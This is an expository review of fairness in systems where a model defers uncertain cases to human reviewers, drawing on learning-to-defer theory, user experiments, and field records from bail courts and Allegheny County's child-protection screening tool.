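
Designers usually add fairness to learning to defer either as a penalty or as a limit that the system must meet, according to the survey *AI, Meet Human* (2024). A limit on the combined decisions is necessary because fairness in the parts does not guarantee fairness in the whole. Charusaie and Samadi (2024), in *A Unifying Post-Processing Framework for Multi-Objective Learn-to-Defer Problems*, point out that a fair model and a fair human can together make an unfair system. In a constructed example, half of each group's loan files are routine and half are unusual:

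| | Model's error rate | Human's error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Group A, routine files | 0% | 40% |
| Group A, unusual files | 40% | 0% |
| Group B, routine files | 0% | 0% |
| Group B, unusual files | 40% | 40% |

The model and the human each err on 20% of each group's files. If the model defers the unusual files to the human, the error rate falls to 0% for group A but stays at 20% for group B, because the human decides A's unusual files correctly but errs on the same B files as the model. Auditing the model and the human separately would find no gap between the groups.

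Mozannar and colleagues show how to require the whole system's error rate to be the same for every group. They add this constraint to a mixed-integer linear program, an exact optimisation method, which chooses a linear rule for predicting and another for deferring at the same time.

The method is slow on large datasets. Mozannar and colleagues prove that even when a perfect pair of linear rules exists, no efficient algorithm is guaranteed to find one that does noticeably better than chance, unless a widely held assumption in computer science is false. Their main experiments measured accuracy and coverage, not the effect of the fairness constraint.

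Requiring equal error rates has the same weakness as penalising the gap. In the first example, where reviewers err on 50% of B's uncertain cases, every way of equalising the error rates raises A's rate to at least 12%. But the program accepts any linear constraint, so a designer could instead cap each group's error rate at 12%. Learning to defer, with error rates of 8% for A and 12% for B, would meet this cap without raising A's rate.

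Charusaie and Samadi derive the best rule under many kinds of constraint, including demographic parity and equalised odds. For demographic parity, the system gives each of its options a score and takes the highest:

- Refusing scores the probability that the person is truly negative.
- Approving scores the probability that the person is truly positive, plus a bonus *b*.
- Deferring scores the probability that the human will be right, plus *b* times the probability that the human will approve.

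The bonus is positive for a group that needs more approvals and negative for the other. Suppose an applicant has a 60% chance of repaying, and the human has a 70% chance of being right but only a 40% chance of approving. Without a bonus, deferring scores 0.7 and approving scores 0.6, so the system defers. With a bonus of 0.2, approving scores 0.8 and deferring scores 0.78, so the system approves the applicant itself rather than defer to a more accurate human who refuses too many people from this group.

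Charusaie and Samadi tested their method on COMPAS, using real people's predictions for 1,000 defendants. It achieved smaller gaps in positive decisions between white and non-white defendants than Madras and colleagues' method and an earlier version of Mozannar's approach, though it wasn't necessarily more accurate when large gaps were acceptable. They also used 1.6 million census records on income, with a simulated human who was 85% accurate for white people and 60% for others. The system kept the violation of equalised odds within the chosen limits on new data, and accuracy rose as they loosened the limits. These tests count the human's decisions, but the people who judged the COMPAS cases read short descriptions of defendants and weren't reviewers in a deferral system.

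The bonus requires each person's group as an input when the system makes a decision. *People-Centred Medical Image Analysis via Fairness-Aware Human-AI Cooperation* avoids this by training a separate model for each patient subgroup and a gate whose only input is the image. The gate determines each model's weight and whether a clinician decides alone, together with the models, or not at all. Training still requires patients' groups, and an auditor needs them to measure the gaps.

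### The data that learning to defer needs

Most organisations do not have the data that these methods require. Training needs both a human decision and a true outcome for each case, including cases that the model would normally handle itself. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a shop's fraud analysts, who might review the hardest 5% of purchases. Collecting their decisions on every purchase in the training data would take 20 times as many reviews. A system that learns about several analysts individually needs each of them to review the same purchases, which multiplies the work again.

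The company could train on the 5% of purchases that analysts already review, but those are not a random sample. An analyst who errs on 30% of the hardest purchases may err much less often on ordinary ones. Leitão and colleagues argue that the same problem prevents a deferral system from learning from its own records, because once it is running, it has human decisions only for the cases it deferred. Nobody learns whether a purchase that an analyst blocked was fraudulent, so some true outcomes are missing too.

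Sending a small random share of all cases to humans as well as to the model would fix part of this, because the company could then estimate human error in each group without relying on the model's choice of cases. But the estimates would be least reliable for small groups, the people the fairness argument is meant to help, so the sample would have to be large. Among 1,000 sampled cases, a group that makes up 10% of the population has about 100. If the reviewers err on 30 of them, the 95% margin of error is about 9 percentage points either way, which is often larger than the difference between human and model error that the company is trying to detect.

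Researchers have begun to develop training methods that need fewer demonstrations, for instance in *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations* (2025). Leitão and colleagues suggest training the model first and the deferral rule afterwards. This would also avoid a problem with training the two together, which can leave the model poorly trained on the cases it is likely to defer. The model then performs badly on those cases if analysts are suddenly unavailable. If the cases come mostly from one group, that group would bear most of the extra errors.

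Limited staff time is another problem. If one analyst is better than the rest at everything, a rule that considers each case separately will send that analyst every deferred case, though it might be better overall to reserve the analyst for cases where colleagues do worst. A fairness constraint that holds during training may also stop holding once an overloaded analyst's cases go to someone else.

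Finally, the loss formula assumes that the human's error rate for each kind of case is fixed and doesn't depend on which other cases the model passes on. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) addresses experts who change over time. The deferral rule also changes the mix of cases that reviewers see, which can affect their accuracy. *Too Much of the Same* examined three deferral methods on a chest X-ray dataset where 3% of the training images showed a collapsed lung. The methods deferred about 10% of all images but 38% to 48% of the collapsed-lung cases.

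## Experiments with people who decide the uncertain cases

Simulations of deferral reuse old human decisions, on the assumption that people would decide a case the same way if a model handed it to them. Three experiments tested this by giving people deferred cases. In each one, accuracy changed with the message that came with a case or with the other cases they were given. Three more experiments measured how a model's advice affects decisions about different demographic groups, but in those, people decided every case. None of the six measured how deferral affects different groups, so the experimental evidence on whether deferral is fair is indirect.

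### Telling people that the model has deferred

Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, studied the task of deciding whether photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti contained an animal. About seven in ten don't, because heat or wind can set off the camera. When an animal is there, it can be hard to see because it is far away or camouflaged. The system deferred photographs whose scores fell between two thresholds, which the researchers chose so that about 1% would be deferred. They estimated that this would cut the time needed to check a month's photographs from 302 hours to 3 at most. The model was right on 97.8% of the photographs it kept and 57.7% of those it deferred.

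The researchers recruited 198 people online and showed each of them 80 deferred photographs, 20 under each of four conditions. They chose photographs for which the model's predictions were right exactly half the time.

| What participants saw with the photograph | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the model | 58.4% |
| A message that the model had deferred | 61.9% |
| The model's prediction | about 57% |
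| Both the message and the prediction | about 59% |

(The last two figures follow from averages in the paper.)

The message alone raised accuracy by 3.5 points. Bondi and colleagues suggest that people concentrated more because they took the message to mean the photograph was hard, but the experiment did not test that explanation.

Showing people the model's prediction lowered their accuracy when it was wrong by more than it raised it when it was right. Compared with seeing nothing about the model, accuracy rose by 5.1 points with a right prediction and fell by 8.7 points with a wrong one, to 41.9%, which is worse than guessing. Wrong predictions had the larger effect because more people disagreed with them to begin with. Without seeing the predictions, people agreed with 70% of the right ones but only 45% of the wrong ones. They also followed the model more when they were unsure themselves.

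By these figures, showing reviewers the model's predictions would help only if the model were right on more than 63% of the deferred cases, and a model that defers the cases it finds hard may not be that accurate on them. The harm could also be greater for one group than another. Suppose the model would be right on 60% of the cases it defers from group A and 40% of those from group B. If reviewers reacted as they did in the Serengeti experiment, showing them the predictions would lower their accuracy by 0.4 percentage points for A and 3.2 for B.

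Even when reviewers can't see the model's predictions, their errors are not independent of the model's. People who could not see the predictions were right on 66% of the photographs that the model had classified correctly and 51% of those it had misclassified. A distant animal, for example, is hard for both to spot. Similarly, a credit file with little information could mislead both the model and a loan officer who never sees its score.

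The experiment also shows that people's error rate on ordinary cases can be far lower than their error rate on deferred ones. In the data that the researchers used to choose the thresholds, individual volunteers erred on about 4% of photographs. Participants in the experiment erred on about 40%. The comparison is rough because the participants were different people and the researchers had picked photographs that were especially hard even among deferred ones. But a designer who used 4% in the whole-system formula would greatly overestimate the reviewers' accuracy.

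Two specialists who work with Serengeti photographs took the same test and also did better when they knew that the model had deferred. Bondi and colleagues nevertheless doubt that the specific results would hold for other datasets or levels of expertise.

### When doctors treat a deferral as a clue

Telling people only that "the model has deferred" can still affect their answers. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested this with 259 clinicians in nine US states. The cases were based on real patients with acute respiratory failure, whose common causes are pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. A patient can have any combination of these, and each has its own treatment, so clinicians made three treatment decisions per patient.

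Each clinician first treated three patients without AI. They then treated six more with a model that scored how likely each condition was. For 125 clinicians, the system showed every score. For the other 134, it withheld some scores and displayed "the model defers to you" instead. The researchers used the true diagnoses to withhold every wrong prediction, plus a few right ones that made up about 11% of those withheld. No hospital system could select so well, but the design separates how clinicians react to a deferral from how well the system chooses what to defer.

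The results below cover only the decisions for which the system had marked its prediction as one to withhold.

| | No AI | Prediction shown | Prediction withheld, with message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| False positive rate (unnecessary treatment) | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| False negative rate (missed treatment) | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Wrong predictions led clinicians to treat more patients who did not need treatment and to miss more who did. Withholding the predictions removed the extra unnecessary treatments but not the extra missed treatments. Accuracy was still 7 points lower than with no AI. That difference was not statistically significant, but the rise in missed treatments was. Jabbour and colleagues note that undertreatment may be the more harmful error for these patients.

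They offer two possible explanations. Clinicians may have taken a deferral on pneumonia to mean that the patient probably didn't have it, even though they had all ticked a box confirming that the model "may or may not believe the patient has the condition". Or the conditions with visible scores may have come to mind more easily. The Serengeti experiment had only one question per photograph, so no other prediction could draw attention away from it, which may be why the message helped there.

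Every clinician saw the patients without AI first, so tiredness or practice could explain some of the difference from that baseline. The comparison between the two versions of the AI doesn't have this problem, because the researchers assigned clinicians to the versions at random.

The reaction also seemed to depend on the reviewer. Among clinicians who had never used a decision-support tool at work, the rate of missed treatments was 13 points higher with deferral than without AI, compared with only 2 points higher among those who had. The researchers did not test these differences for significance, and the clinicians who had used such a tool were more often male, older and physicians, so prior use may not be the cause. The researchers did not compare groups of patients.

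Even so, the results suggest how deferral could affect groups of patients differently without any prejudice from the clinician. In a constructed example, the model defers 1,000 possible diagnoses in each of two groups. In group A, 20% of them are conditions the patient really has, and in group B 60% are. If clinicians make errors at the rates in the study, the results are:

| | Error rate on deferred cases, group A | Error rate on deferred cases, group B |
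|---|---|---|
| Clinicians who work without AI | 38% | 35% |
| Clinicians who see the deferral message | 41% | 42% |

The message adds 3 points of error in group A and 7 in group B, even though clinicians react to it the same way for both groups. The increase is larger in B because more of its patients need treatment, and the message makes missed treatment more common.

### A pile with too much of one kind

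Deferral also changes the mix of cases reviewers see. The methods that *Too Much of the Same* examined over-selected whichever class was rare in the training data, and not only for chest X-rays. When the researchers reduced the number of training examples from one class in a dataset of offensive tweets, that class's share of the tweets deferred by one method rose from 47% to 92%.

In an experiment on how an uneven mix of deferred cases affects the people who decide them, 226 online participants sorted 150 deferred images of galaxies into "smooth" and "non-smooth". Some got an even mix, and others got a set in which 90% of the images were of one kind. All the images came from the same two pools, so the sets differed in their mix but not in how hard each kind of image was. Participants knew that a model had deferred the images, but they didn't know the mix and never learned whether their answers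 were right.

| Mix of images | Accuracy on smooth galaxies | Accuracy on non-smooth galaxies | Accuracy on all images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% smooth | 62% | 86% | 65% |
| Half and half | 72% | 78% | 75% |
| 90% non-smooth | 79% | 65% | 66% |

(The 78% and the 65% for non-smooth galaxies follow from the other figures.)

People did worse on whichever kind of image made up most of their pile and tended to do better on the rare kind. A statistical analysis that gave the two kinds equal weight found no overall effect. But because most images in a skewed pile are of the common kind, the share of wrong answers rose from 25% to about 35%.

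Participants seem to have expected a more even mix. When 90% of the images were smooth, people labelled only about 57% of them smooth, judging from the accuracy figures. They would have labelled about 67% smooth if they had judged each image as participants with the even mix did. The researchers compare this to students who begin to doubt their answers after a long run of the same letter in a multiple-choice test. In an exploratory analysis, participants with a skewed mix, but not those with the even mix, were more likely to be wrong when they switched answers after a long run of identical ones.

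Earlier research on baggage screening and mammograms found nearly the opposite effect, in which people miss a target because it is rare. The difference may arise because baggage screeners expect almost every bag to be safe, while the galaxy participants had practised on equal numbers of smooth and non-smooth galaxies. If so, the direction of the effect in a bank or a hospital would depend on what its reviewers expect to see. The researchers suggest telling reviewers that the mix may be uneven, but did not test whether this helps.

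The experiment compared kinds of galaxy, but a deferral rule can produce equally unbalanced sets of people. In the earlier two-score example of Canetti and colleagues' method, 240 of the 300 people deferred from group 1 were truly positive, compared with 60 of the 300 from group 2. Suppose a different reviewer handles each group, and both expect an even split between positives and negatives. Group 1's reviewer would wrongly label some people negative, and group 2's would wrongly label some positive. The groups' rates of positive decisions would move closer together, which looks like progress towards demographic parity, but both groups would get more wrong decisions.

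If the reviewers instead shared one mixed pile, half of the people in it would be truly positive and the problem might disappear. How a company divides the work could therefore change its error rates by group, even with the same model, deferral rule and staff. A company can easily cause this by accident, for instance by assigning cases to reviewers by language or region.

### Longer lists for the groups that a model finds harder

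In the experiments that compare demographic groups, people instead decide every case, with some help from a model. The experiment closest to deferral is in *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact* (Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues, 2024). Its model gave people a list of likely answers that grew with the model's uncertainty. It might list only "nurse" when it was confident that a photograph showed a nurse, but five occupations when it was unsure. A list of every possible answer would give the person no information, so a long list is a partial form of abstention.

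The lists came from *conformal prediction*, which scores how badly each possible answer fits a case and lists every answer that scores below a cut-off. The developer sets the cut-off using cases with known answers, so that the list contains the right answer at a chosen rate, which was 90% in these experiments. Researchers call this rate coverage, but *hit rate* is clearer here because it can't be confused with the share of cases a model retains.

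A single cut-off gives a 90% hit rate on average, but the rate may be higher for some groups and lower for others. One common proposal for making the lists fair is to use a separate cut-off for each group, so that every group has a hit rate of 90%. Cresswell and colleagues expected this to backfire. They registered their hypotheses in advance and tested them on 600 people, with 200 for each of three tasks:

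- **Photographs:** participants saw a person for one second and chose one of 20 occupations. The groups were four age categories, one of them for people of unknown age.
- **Biographies:** participants read a short biography and chose one of 10 occupations. The groups were women and men.
- **Voice recordings:** participants heard an actor speak a short phrase and chose one of eight emotions. The groups were again women and men.

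For each task, the researchers randomly assigned 50 people to work without help and 50 to each of three kinds of list. Everyone answered 50 questions after 20 practice ones. The table compares the lists from a single cut-off with the lists with equal hit rates. The last column divides the benefit for the group that gained most by the benefit for the group that gained least, so 1 means the lists helped all groups equally.

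| Task | Kind of list | Largest gap in hit rate | Largest gap in average list length | Ratio of benefits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | Single cut-off | 11.4 points | 0.75 answers | 1.26 |
| Photographs | Equal hit rates | 2.6 points | 3.16 answers | 1.51 |
| Biographies | Single cut-off | 2.7 points | 0.03 answers | 1.12 |
| Biographies | Equal hit rates | 0 points | 0.43 answers | 1.33 |
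| Voice recordings | Single cut-off | 3.9 points | 0.07 answers | 1.01 |
| Voice recordings | Equal hit rates | 0.6 points | 0.71 answers | 1.28 |

On photographs, the lists with equal hit rates multiplied the odds of a right answer by 1.37 for younger people and by 0.91 for older people. If participants without help were right about 60% of the photographs in both groups, the lists would raise their accuracy to 67% for younger people and lower it to 58% for older people.

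The length of the lists explains most of this. The model was more accurate on photographs of younger people, so a short list reached a 90% hit rate for them. For older people, it had to add more occupations, which made the list more likely to include the right answer but also gave the participant more wrong answers to choose from. In the extreme case where a participant picks at random, a list of two that contains the right answer 80% of the time gives an accuracy of 40%, while a list of five that contains it 90% of the time gives only 18%. Real participants also use their own judgement, but they face the same trade-off.

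Across the experiments, gaps in benefit were associated with gaps in list length, not in hit rate. The one clear exception was on biographies, with the third kind of list, which aimed for a fixed average length over all cases. These lists were almost exactly as long for women as for men, yet the ratio of benefits was 1.34, as large as with equal hit rates. Cresswell and colleagues recommend making list lengths equal across groups. That is reasonable given the overall pattern, but they didn't test lists designed to do this, and the exception suggests that it won't always work.

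Some results for individual groups are also uncertain. For instance, the apparent harm to older people was not statistically significant. The evidence is stronger that equal hit rates widened the gap in benefit on all three tasks.

Ordinary deferral can have the same problem when the model must meet the same error limit for every group, as in Grimbly's test on African languages. In both designs, every group gets the same guarantee about the model's output, but the group with harder cases gets less practical help from it, and with deferral the human has to make up the whole difference.

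### Fair and discriminatory advice

The decision-maker's preferences can matter as well as the amount of help they get. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre studied this with people who make such decisions for a living. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first recruited 528 people in Italy and Germany to act as applicants. The applicants added up numbers for five minutes, as a stand-in for a job, and decided how much of a loan to pay back.

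Then 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking each chose between two applicants 12 times. Their pay depended on how well a chosen applicant had done the sums or how much that applicant had repaid. About a third worked without AI. Another third got advice from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest from a "generic" model that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told participants which kind of model they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

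Participants followed the two models equally often, so the warning made no visible difference. Even when a model graded one applicant two steps above the other, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the advice.

Without AI, the professionals favoured women over men and Germans over Italians among otherwise similar applicants. With the fair model, they no longer favoured women but still favoured Germans. With the generic model, they favoured men and Germans. AI advice can therefore push people's decisions towards discrimination as well as fairness, and telling people that a model discriminates is not enough to stop its advice from biasing their decisions.

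Before seeing any applicants, participants stated which genders and nationalities they preferred, and these preferences affected their choices about equally with the fair model, the generic model and no model. The experiment found no sign that accurate advice helped prejudiced people discriminate more precisely. Some researchers had worried about this because an employer who prefers men, for example, could use reliable scores to pick out every man who is only slightly worse than the best woman, whereas an employer without scores would sometimes misjudge and hire the woman.

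In interviews afterwards, some participants said they would put their company's interests above their own view of fairness. They also asked for guidance on when to overrule a model. *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (European Commission, EU Policy Lab, 2025) concludes that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination and calls for continuous monitoring of the decisions people make with AI. That would mean auditing the whole process, which the whole-system error rate also covers.

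The experiment measured whether gender or nationality changed a choice, not whether the choice was wrong, so it provides little evidence about equalised odds. Leaving out gender and nationality also made the models less accurate, with the hiring model falling from 91% to 85%. The participants who worked without AI are the most relevant to strict deferral, where the reviewer never sees a prediction. They preferred Germans and women, so if a bank used the fair model for clear cases and gave the rest to people like them, it would bring those preferences into the uncertain cases.

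Other research suggests that people adopt a model's bias. HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* describes a University of Washington laboratory experiment on recruitment. Bias fell by 13% when participants started with an implicit association test, which is meant to detect unconscious bias.

Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess (2021), in *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions*, prove that hiding group membership from the model can make a biased person's decisions less equal when that person overestimates the difference between two groups. Suppose a teacher expects boys to average 65 on a test and girls 55, while the true averages are 61 and 59. An overall average of 60 fits the teacher's expectations and gives no reason to change them, but separate averages for boys and girls would show that the gap is smaller. In their experiment, 1,241 people guessed other people's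 scores on a maths test. When shown averages that ignored gender, participants guessed higher scores for men on average, although women had done better. When shown separate averages for men and women, the difference disappeared. Among men and women of similar age and education, however, the guesses were about equal with the gender-blind averages and favoured women with the separate ones. Gillis and colleagues describe these results as preliminary.

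### The experiment that is missing

| Study | Which cases people decided | Groups compared among the cases |
|---|---|---|
| Bondi and colleagues | Deferred photographs | None |
| Jabbour and colleagues | All patients, with some predictions withheld | None |
| *Too Much of the Same* | Deferred images | Two kinds of galaxy |
| Cresswell and colleagues | Every case, with a list of answers | Age or gender |
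| Gaudeul and colleagues | Every case, with or without advice | Gender and nationality |
| Gillis and colleagues | Every case, with an average score | Gender |

The results in the two halves of the table can't simply be combined. The experiments in the top half show that people judge deferred cases differently, but not whether the change is larger for some demographic groups. Those in the bottom half show that bias can come from the model or the person, but they used a general mix of cases rather than ones a model had found hard. The experiments don't show whether prejudice matters more in hard cases, because the evidence in the file is less conclusive, or less, because a deferral message might make people more careful.

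An experiment that settled this would need to separate three sources of error: bias that reviewers take over from the model, bias of their own, and changes that come from being handed a selected pile. It could do so by giving the same deferred files to different reviewers in different ways. The numbers here are invented:

| How reviewers receive the files | Error rate, group A | Error rate, group B | Gap |
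|---|---|---|---|
| Among ordinary files, with no mention of a model | 25% | 30% | 5 points |
| In a pile of deferred files, with a message | 27% | 36% | 9 points |
| In the same pile, with the model's predictions | 28% | 42% | 14 points |

In this example, the selected pile and its message add 4 points to the gap, and the model's predictions add another 5. The first 5 points could reflect the reviewers' own bias, or B's files could be harder to judge. To find out, the researchers could change only the name on a file, from one that suggests group A to one that suggests group B. If reviewers then decide differently, they are reacting to the group and not to the evidence.

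The remedy depends on the source of the gap. Hiding the predictions would remove only the last 5 points. If the gap comes from the pile of files each reviewer gets, a company could mix in some ordinary files or spread each group's files across several reviewers. If the reviewers themselves are biased, neither change will help much, and the company may do better to have the model decide more of that group's cases or to find other reviewers.

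Such an experiment would not need to be unusually large. If reviewers err on about 40% of files, an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point change in the gap requires roughly 3,000 decisions per group in each arm. With two groups and two arms, that is 12,000 decisions, or somewhat more because decisions by the same reviewer tend to be alike. Cresswell and colleagues collected 30,000 decisions, and the galaxy experiment included 33,900. Finding realistic files with known right answers would be harder, since a lender has no repayment records for the applicants it refused.

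## Records of human decisions in working systems

Courts and child-protection agencies keep records of decisions about people of different races. In most of these records, an official saw an algorithm's score or recommendation on nearly every case and could overrule it. This is not deferral, because the algorithm never decided a case alone, but the records show how officials used their discretion when the consequences were real. In Kentucky, that discretion widened the gap between Black and white defendants. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, it kept the gap between Black and white children well below what the algorithm alone would have produced.

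### Bail judges who overrule a risk score

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city. The judges decide whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. The law lets them consider only the risk of misconduct, which means missing a court date or being arrested again. The study contains no evidence about lenders, although later papers sometimes cite it as if it did.

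For each defendant, the judge gets a report with two risk scores from 1 to 6 and a recommendation. The algorithm recommends detention for anyone with the top score for new arrests, about 16% of cases, and release for everyone else. The report also gives facts that the algorithm doesn't use, such as the defendant's race, home address and a description of the charges. Across 37,855 cases from October 2016 to March 2020, 54% of the people whom the algorithm would have detained went free before trial, and 12% of those it would have released stayed in jail. Overrides were also frequent in a study described in *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, where judges followed a risk tool's recommendations 70% of the time.

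A judge can release more people than the algorithm would without being worse at predicting misconduct. To separate skill from leniency, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. If a judge releases 80% of defendants, the algorithm is assumed to release the 80% with the lowest risk scores. The judge's overrides improve on the algorithm if the people the judge releases commit less misconduct than those 80% would have.

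By this measure, 10% of the judges did better than the algorithm and 90% did worse. About 69% (standard error 14 points) did worse than they would have by choosing at random whom to release. On average, the judges' discretion raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%.

The detained defendants may even have been safer than the released ones. Of the defendants the judges released, 15.9% committed misconduct. Angelova and colleagues estimate that the rate would have been 14.7% if the judges had released everyone. These figures imply that about 9% of the detained defendants would have committed misconduct, although the margin of error runs from zero to about 20%.

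The researchers also compared release rates for white and non-white defendants who were equally likely to commit misconduct. For about a third of the judges, the gap between these groups was smaller than it would have been under the algorithm. These judges also tended to be more accurate than the algorithm, so the less accurate judges were not giving up accuracy for the sake of racial fairness.

Little on a judge's CV predicted who would do well. Experience, race, gender, political party and a law degree made no significant difference, and neither did how often the judge overruled the algorithm. Former police officers were 25 points less likely than the others to be in the better group. (Estimates for individual judges are noisy, so this group includes every judge whose probability of doing worse than the algorithm was below 90%.)

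It seems to have mattered how judges used facts that the algorithm lacked. Angelova and colleagues trained a model to predict each group's release decisions from only the information the algorithm uses. The better judges did better than the model of their own behaviour, so the extra facts probably helped them, while the weaker judges did worse than theirs. The weaker judges also overreacted to other people's cases. After a hearing for someone arrested for a serious violent felony while on release, their release rate fell by 5.6 points over their next four shifts, while the better judges' rate barely changed. In a survey that 28 of the judges answered, the weaker ones gave more weight to demographic facts such as race, and the better ones to mental health, addiction and financial resources.

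These results suggest that in a deferral system, which human gets the case matters a great deal. They do not show that the typical judge would do worse than the algorithm on deferred cases, because the study averages over every override, including those where the score was a good guide. A judge might do better on defendants for whom the score gives little information.

### How fair-minded judges can widen a gap

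Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied bail decisions in Kentucky, where judges are free to depart from the advice. Court staff score each defendant's risk from 0 to 24, and judges could already learn whether it was low, moderate or high. In June 2011 the state also began to recommend no money bail for defendants who scored below 14, which covers low and moderate risk. Defendants with higher scores got no recommendation, so Albright could use them to estimate what would have happened without the change.

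The recommendation raised the share of eligible defendants who avoided money bail by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants but only 9.4 points for Black defendants. Before the change, judges had treated Black and white defendants with the same scores similarly. If judges had followed the recommendations exactly, Black defendants would have been 3.3 points less likely than white defendants to avoid money bail, because their risk scores were higher on average. The actual gap was 9.3 points.

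Most of the difference arose between judges. When Albright allowed each judge to have a different overall response to the recommendations, the racial difference shrank by three quarters and was no longer statistically significant. Judges work in particular counties, and in over half of Kentucky's counties fewer than 5% of defendants are Black. Judges who saw more Black defendants changed their behaviour less. A constructed example shows how this can produce a gap across the state:

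| | White defendants | Black defendants | Rise in lenient decisions, same for both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rural judge | 900 | 100 | 20 points |
| City judge | 300 | 300 | 5 points |
| Average rise across the state | 16.3 points | 8.8 points | |

Neither judge treats Black and white defendants differently, but white defendants gain almost twice as much because more of them come before the judge who follows the advice. As in the earlier example of a fair model and a fair human, auditing each judge separately would find no unequal treatment. Deferral could have the same effect if a company sent deferred cases to regional offices that differed in strictness.

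Albright suggests that a recommendation protects a judge from some of the blame if a released defendant commits a crime. Kentucky voters elect these judges, who may feel less protected in more racially mixed places. The evidence for this explanation is thin, because the link between a judge's response and the share of Black defendants lost statistical significance once Albright accounted for whether the county was rural. The finding on race itself is also less settled than the effect of the recommendations. A later version of the paper, Albright (2025), estimates that recommendations alone raised lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases, but drops the section on race.

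The results cover only the first two years of the policy. The Intercept (2020) reported that judges later returned to their old habits and that, according to the law professor Megan Stevenson, more than half of the reform's initial effect had disappeared by the start of 2016. Nobody oversaw how judges used the scores, and judges faced no penalty for ignoring them.

### Child-protection workers in Allegheny County

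Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, runs a hotline for reports of child abuse and neglect. The law requires an investigation for some reports, and staff decide whether to investigate the rest. Since August 2016 they have had the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which uses county records about the family to give each report a score from 1 to 20. Staff can overrule the tool, but they need a supervisor's approval to close a case without an investigation if it predicts a very high risk that the child will be removed from home.

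Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, compared the staff's actual decisions with those of a hypothetical policy that investigates every child with a score of 15 or more and nobody else. They found that the policy would have had a gap of 20 percentage points between the investigation rates for Black and white children, while the staff's decisions had a gap of 9. The county then gave them better data, and Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in an *Extended Analysis* of the paper, repeated the calculations:

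| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tool alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |
| Staff with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| Staff before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |

The main result held, but the table gives a reason for caution in interpreting it. Staff with the tool had a far smaller gap than the tool would have had alone, but almost the same gap as before they got it. In interviews, staff said they weighed everything they knew about a family and adjusted for the tool's limitations. The numbers are consistent with that account, but also with the simpler one that staff largely kept deciding as before.

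The correction reversed another result. In the original analysis, the tool alone was more accurate than staff who used it (51.0% against 46.5%), but in the corrected analysis it was less accurate (48.4% against 50.4%). Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw a conclusion about which is more accurate. The racial gap in accuracy changed little, at 13.6 points for the tool alone and 5.8 for staff with the tool. Accuracy here is measured against the outcomes the tool predicts, a removal from home or another report, but the staff were also trying to judge other things.

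In *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026) object that the comparison is purely theoretical because the county never meant the tool to work without people. Cheng and colleagues also call the policy hypothetical. They chose it because critics feared that the county might automate the decisions to save money.

The hypothetical policy would also have investigated about 59% of Black and white children combined, compared with the staff's 47%, which could explain part of the extra gap. But a stricter policy that investigated only the highest-risk cases would have covered 27% of these children and still had a gap of 11.7 points, so the higher investigation rate cannot explain the whole result.

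Rittenhouse and colleagues prefer to compare decisions before and after the county introduced the tool, using reports from 2010 to 2020. Before the tool, staff were 11 points more likely to investigate a report about a Black child than one about a white child. Among children with the same potential for future maltreatment, the gap was still about 9 to 10 points. The tool reduced the overall gap by 3.3 points. It also nearly halved the gap in removals from home within three months, reducing it by about 1.7 points. False positives and false negatives became less common for both Black and white children, so the gaps did not narrow because decisions about white children got worse. Two of the three researchers helped to develop the tool, so an independent replication would be useful.

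The two sets of findings are compatible. The gap was smaller when staff and the tool worked together than it would have been under the tool alone, and probably somewhat smaller than under staff alone. How much smaller depends on the data. Stapleton and colleagues' figures, based on reports from 2015 onwards, imply a fall of 0.7 points. Rittenhouse and colleagues used a longer period and a method designed to isolate the tool's effect.

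Another child-protection study, *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025), came closer to a controlled experiment by giving workers access to a risk score at random. Access reduced the racial gap in investigations among low-risk children, perhaps because a low score led workers to compare a Black child with other low-risk children instead of relying on a stereotype. According to Rittenhouse and colleagues, only 4% of the children in that system were Black, so the result may not apply to places like Allegheny County, where more than half of reports involve a Black child.

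### Staff who noticed that the scores were wrong

During the Allegheny tool's first months, a software fault often kept the system from retrieving parts of a family's history. The system treated the missing parts as zero, so staff sometimes saw the wrong score. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examines whether staff caught these mistakes by recalculating the scores the tool should have shown and comparing them with what staff did on 11,802 reports.

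Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, staff investigated almost 60% of those whose score was too low and about 30% of the others. Investigators then opened a case for more than half of the families they visited in the first group and 15% of those they visited in the second, so the staff had found many families who needed attention.

Staff were less good at overriding scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of the cases that the system labelled as mandatory investigations, and 57% of the cases where that label was a mistake. The need for a supervisor's approval may partly explain this.

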